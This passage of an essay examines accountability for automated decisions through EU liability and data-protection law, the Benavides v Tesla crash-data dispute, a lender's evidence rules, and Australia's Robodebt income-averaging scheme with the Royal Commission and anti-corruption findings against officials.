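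This reverses what happened in Misra's case, where missing evidence counted in the machine's favour. A company could now lose a case because it mislaid a file about a product that worked perfectly, and manufacturers may object to that. But the company can still prove that the product was sound, and it is much better placed than its customers to keep files safe.

The directive would not help the van buyer, though. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses such as a refused loan or the sums subpostmasters paid to cover false shortfalls. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a companion directive that would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI in claims based on fault.

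Data protection law can help a person who disputes an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, and in February 2025 it decided what people may learn about such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found her credit inadequate. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It suggested that she could be told how much different personal data would have changed the result.

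The credit agency had relied on trade secrecy, but the court held that national law may not set a general rule denying access on that ground. Instead, the agency must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

For the van buyer, an explanation of that kind could be a single sentence saying that the lender recorded her income as 1,400 and would have approved her at 2,000. She could compare the first figure with her payslip and find the error in seconds. An expert on the scoring model could not find it without her. The explanation is still a self-report, but it gives the person with the best independent evidence something specific to check.

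### Benavides v Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and struck a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

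Within minutes of the collision, the car sent Tesla a file of data about it and deleted its own copy. When Angulo and the family of Benavides sued, Tesla said it could not find the file. An expert hired by the plaintiffs examined the car's computer and recovered data from it, along with evidence that the upload had reached Tesla. The company then located its copy. Tesla denied hiding anything and said it had made mistakes in handling the data.

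In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million to punish Tesla. Tesla maintained that McGee alone was to blame because he had looked away and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The judge, Beth Bloom, later refused to set the verdict aside.

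Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the missing file influenced this one. In both this case and Misra's, the company that might be at fault held the data, and a defendant or claimant had to take its word for what existed. But Benavides's family had access to the car, which contained evidence that Tesla could not edit, while Misra's branch terminal gave her no comparable trace of what Fujitsu's staff had done. The evidence of the upload mattered because it showed that a file had reached Tesla, whatever the company's own searches found. The lender's gateway could provide similar evidence by recording the time and fingerprint of every file it sends to the scanner's supplier.

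American law is more lenient than the EU directive when data is permanently lost. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. Intent is hard for an outsider to prove. The rule protects careful companies that lose data in a disk failure, but it also gives careless companies little reason to improve their records.

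### Settling the burden of proof before a dispute

Without waiting for Parliament, the lender can agree with the ombudsman, its staff and its supplier on who must produce which evidence and what happens if they don't. In the table, a party that controls the evidence on a disputed point loses that point if it fails to hand the evidence over.

| Dispute | What the lender or supplier must produce | If it produces nothing |
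|---|---|---|
| The applicant says the lender misread her income | The payslip image and the scanner's known faults | The lender accepts the figure on her paper payslip |
| The applicant says nobody reviewed her file | The list of file openings from the document store | A new officer reviews the application from the beginning |
| The lender blames the scanner and the supplier denies a fault | The supplier's error log and its test results on faint print | The supplier pays for correcting the affected refusals |
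| Pryce accuses an officer of passing a file unread | The officer's full queue that day, and proof that the clocks were right | The lender imposes no penalty |
| The lender accuses an applicant of forging a payslip | Confirmation from the employer, besides everything in the first row | The lender drops the accusation and tells no other lender |

Under the first two rows, an applicant may occasionally get a fresh decision that she didn't deserve. This takes a few minutes of an officer's time, and the lender still refuses her if her true income is too low.

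The last two rows need a stricter standard because they involve accusing someone of wrongdoing. Suppose the scanner reads 1,400 and the applicant's paper payslip reads 2,400. The lender's software could flag this as a forgery, and a clerk who trusted the scanner would agree. If one payslip in a thousand is misread, one in a thousand is forged, and the software can't tell the two apart, there is an even chance that a flagged applicant is honest. Her failure to explain the difference shouldn't count against her either, since she has never seen the scanner. The lender should call her employer before accusing her of anything.

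## The whole procedure applied to Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services used to check with employers before it accused people on benefits of hiding their wages. Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, it stopped doing this and left the people it accused to prove that they owed nothing.

The department paid benefits according to what people earned each fortnight, and they reported those earnings themselves. The tax office's figure covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how the scheme compared the two:

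1. Take the person's employment income for the year from the tax office.
2. Divide it by 26 and assign an equal share to every fortnight.
3. Compare that share with the income she reported for each fortnight in which she received a benefit.
4. If the share is higher, invite her to prove that she did not under-report.
5. If she fails to, recalculate her benefit and demand the difference.

Suppose a woman works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

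| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | $100 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The software calculates that she earned $1,000 in each fortnight she was unemployed and owes 13 × $450, or $5,850. She actually owes nothing. Averaging also halves her income for the months she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error does not reduce the false debt.

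The mismatch was poor evidence of dishonesty, because it would appear for almost anyone with irregular work, however honestly they had reported. The woman might struggle to disprove the alleged debt, because she would have to show that she earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, and employers do not issue payslips for weeks when an employee didn't work. The scheme went back to the tax year 2010–11, so a letter in late 2016 could concern a job that had ended six years earlier. According to a draft briefing from July 2015, 60 per cent of people in the pilot did not respond, and the department raised debts against them anyway. People may have failed to respond because they had no defence, but also because they never saw the letter.

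### Debts, refunds and settlements

The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The government later cancelled every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, was one of the people who paid. She had agreed to a payment plan, but in 2017 the government took $11,500 from her bank account without warning, and she could not afford medical care for her sick daughter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), which tells her story, also reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

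In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. That November, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated this way. It then stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. A year later it settled a class action by agreeing to repay $751 million and pay $112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation.

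The claimants appealed against that settlement in 2024, after a public inquiry had exposed more about the scheme, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. About 125,000 claimants will share the money, an average of $3,800 each. The programme's designers had forecast savings of $1.2 billion, but The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

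The inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Its *Report* (July 2023) lists 57 recommendations and calls Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek repeat that phrase on the government's behalf in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*.

### Whether there was a gap

Robodebt's central rule was a division by 26, chosen by people whose names are known, so nobody lost control of the scheme in the way Matthias feared. Its failure was also foreseeable. When Justice Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he wrote that it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits do not earn a steady income.

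Comparing the software with a person doing the same job supports the same conclusion. Before the scheme, a compliance officer would usually contact the recipient and look for evidence from other sources, such as employers. Officers sometimes averaged a year's income, but only when a full search had found too little evidence. An officer who skipped the search and sent a demand for repayment would have had to answer for it.

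Human Services could carry out fewer than 30,000 of these investigations a year. The proposal was for about 867,000 checks over three years, or 289,000 a year, without a matching increase in staff. The savings therefore depended on leaving out the search. The software helped remove a responsible person from each case only because officials had designed the scheme to work without one.

Robodebt's early stages best fit what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in active responsibility. The Department of Social Services was in charge of policy and knew that the law required income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight. The branch of Human Services that designed the scheme knew little of the law and did not properly involve the department's lawyers. Each department had a reason to regard legality as the other's job. A public accountability gap followed, because neither the Cabinet nor the Ombudsman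 received a full explanation of what the software did.

### Who was supposed to answer

The formal rules assigned responsibility clearly. A minister who took a proposal to the Cabinet had to accept full responsibility for the accuracy of its advice. The minister for social services in early 2015 was Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister. His department's most senior official had also signed the proposal, certifying that it met the Cabinet's requirements.

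Morrison had seen a briefing of 12 February 2015 which warned that averaging would require new legislation and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. He authorised officials to develop the idea further. The version of the proposal that went to the Cabinet's expenditure committee on 25 March did not mention averaging or any legal obstacle, and the committee approved it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted Morrison's evidence that he saw no inconsistency between the two documents. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, working mainly from summaries. The commission reasoned that if he had asked why the legal problem had gone, his department would probably have told him that it now understood the scheme better. In a statement quoted by AAP News, Morrison said that "departmental advice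 and warranties provided to ministers were wrong".

This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, but a weaker one to the question British regulators put to Carlos Abarca at TSB, which was whether he had taken reasonable steps to check an assurance. When a minister has 51 proposals to consider, his signature adds little to what his department has told him, as with a credit officer who has 100 files a day. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the most effective remedy would be to require a written opinion from an independent lawyer with any such proposal. The committee could then rely on more than the assurances of the people who wanted the scheme.

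### Who warned, and who could have stopped it

In 2014 Social Services obtained legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and told Human Services that the scheme would need legislation. On 26 February 2015 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Human Services that her "bottom line" was no change in how officials calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two of Wilson's colleagues that a revised proposal would not use averaging, but it still did. By 25 March the two colleagues knew this, but had come to accept the argument that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the old practice of averaging as a last resort. Wilson found out later, probably soon after the approval, and eventually accepted the same argument.

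By the end of 2016 the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services sent his office the 2014 advice along with a more favourable opinion it had obtained after the inquiry began. It left out the instructions given to the lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice. According to the Royal Commission, those instructions would have shown that the advice concerned the same scheme. In a covering explanation, Social Services also wrongly claimed that Human Services had since changed its plans. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

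The Ombudsman could have asked for those instructions, or had his own lawyer review the scheme from the beginning. Testing the debts would have needed even less cooperation, because employers could have supplied the dates of work for a random sample. If one debt in ten was wrong, a sample of 29 had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong debt. Finding wrong debts would have shown that the demands were unreliable, though a court or a lawyer would still have had to decide whether they were illegal.

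In 2018 Renée Leon, then secretary of Human Services, raised concerns about Robodebt's legality with her chief counsel, Annette Musolino. The Solicitor-General did not advise until September 2019. So at least two departments, a minister and an Ombudsman had a chance to stop the scheme, and all but the Ombudsman could have stopped or suspended it themselves.

### Reconstructing the decisions

Robodebt had one excellent independent record, the tax office's figure for each person's yearly income. Human Services could not alter this figure, and it was probably right in most cases, but it did not show how much someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The recipients' own reports, made at the time, covered each fortnight. The scheme replaced them with estimates based on the yearly figure.

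No comparable record existed of the officials' decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme said it quoted emails, briefs and other documents at length because there was so little direct evidence of what had happened. It had the power to demand such documents. The government handed over more than 958,000 of them, and the Commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. Few people who dispute a decision could get even a small part of that evidence.

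The case against Withnell shows how investigators can test a person's account against documents. He told the Royal Commission that he believed officials had abandoned averaging before the scheme began. He later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he had expected it only as a last resort, after an officer had made a full search. The Anti-Corruption Commission rejected both accounts because Human Services could not have made hundreds of thousands of full searches, and its savings forecasts assumed automatic averaging. Withnell had also edited the July 2015 briefing, which described debts raised against people who had not replied, but he said he must not have noticed that part.

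Withnell's superior, Malisa Golightly, had died before the Royal Commission began, and no email records her telling him to mislead anyone. The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard that she put intense pressure on her staff. It thought she had probably demanded that he find a way round Wilson's condition. But it thought the deception was more likely his own idea. A short written instruction with a name and date would have removed much of the guesswork.

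The two inquiries shared most of their documents, but each had to infer from them what officials believed, and here too they disagreed. The Royal Commission had found it untrue that Morrison was told of an established practice of averaging when people did not respond. The later inquiry found evidence that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, and considered the situation less clear than the Royal Commission had.

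### What happened to the officials

Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter so that publicity would not prejudice any later trial. She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission and others to bodies including the federal police and the public service authorities.

| Person | What the Royal Commission alleged | Finding in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Helped write a proposal that concealed averaging from the Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct, for deliberately misleading Social Services |
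| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct, for deliberately misleading the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for legality in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
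| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Took part in misleading the Cabinet, and blocked legal advice and a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister | May have known the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission made these findings after first deciding, in April 2024, to take no action on any of the referrals. After complaints, its inspector found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and recommended a full investigation. A deputy commissioner led it and heard 39 witnesses in private.

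In September 2024, a public service inquiry found that Campbell had breached the rules on officials' conduct 12 times and Leon 13 times. Leon's breaches included misrepresenting legal advice and delaying advice to the minister. Both women had already left the public service, so they faced no penalty. Campbell's two results are compatible, because an official can fail badly in her duties without being corrupt.

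Withnell and Wilson had retired by the time the National Anti-Corruption Commission made its corruption findings, and it did not refer either of them to prosecutors. The commission can compel witnesses to answer, but the law then prevents prosecutors from using those answers against them, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. The commission thought the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The government released the sealed chapter that month, and the attorney-general told parliament that all the investigations were over.

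De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". Her reaction resembles what Danaher calls a retribution gap, but the cause is different. He worried about harm for which no human deserves punishment, whereas here an official body had found two people seriously corrupt. Witnesses who fear prosecution would otherwise have good reason to say nothing, so the rule on compelled answers gave the public a fuller explanation, though it meant giving up a possible trial. The explanation still came 11 years after the Cabinet committee approved the scheme, far too late for someone facing a demand for $5,850.

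### How much Robodebt says about learning systems

On one reading of the case, responsibility gaps are mostly organisational. The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed Withnell's conduct mainly to ignorance of the law, a failure to involve lawyers, a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure from above. All of these could have occurred in a scheme run on paper. The software mattered because it made 289,000 checks a year affordable, not because it was hard to understand. Its calculation was a division by 26, yet hundreds of thousands of people went without a proper answer for years. Better explanations of complicated models will therefore not be enough to prevent such failures.

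The opposing view is that Robodebt is a poor guide to systems whose behaviour nobody specified. Suppose Human Services had trained a model on old investigations and demanded money from everyone with a high score. If past investigators had mostly pursued casual workers, the model might have learned to give them high scores, although nobody had written such a rule. Lawyers in 2014 could object to averaging because it was in the proposal, but they could not have objected to a pattern that would exist only after training. Officials might honestly have failed to foresee it.

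The second reading is right that the evidence is limited. One scandal cannot show what most responsibility gaps are like, and Robodebt was unusually easy to explain because a newspaper could print the arithmetic. Faults in learned models may be harder to notice and so less likely to lead to a royal commission. If so, the famous examples will make responsibility gaps look more organisational than they are.

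Even so, a learning model would have left the most damaging decisions to officials. They would still have chosen to send demands without contacting employers, to treat silence as proof of a debt, and to go ahead without independent legal advice. Someone could answer for each of those choices without understanding the model's weights. They might be unable to explain why the model had picked out a particular woman, but if an officer had to confirm her dates of work before demanding money, a mistaken score would lead to little more than a phone call to her old employer.
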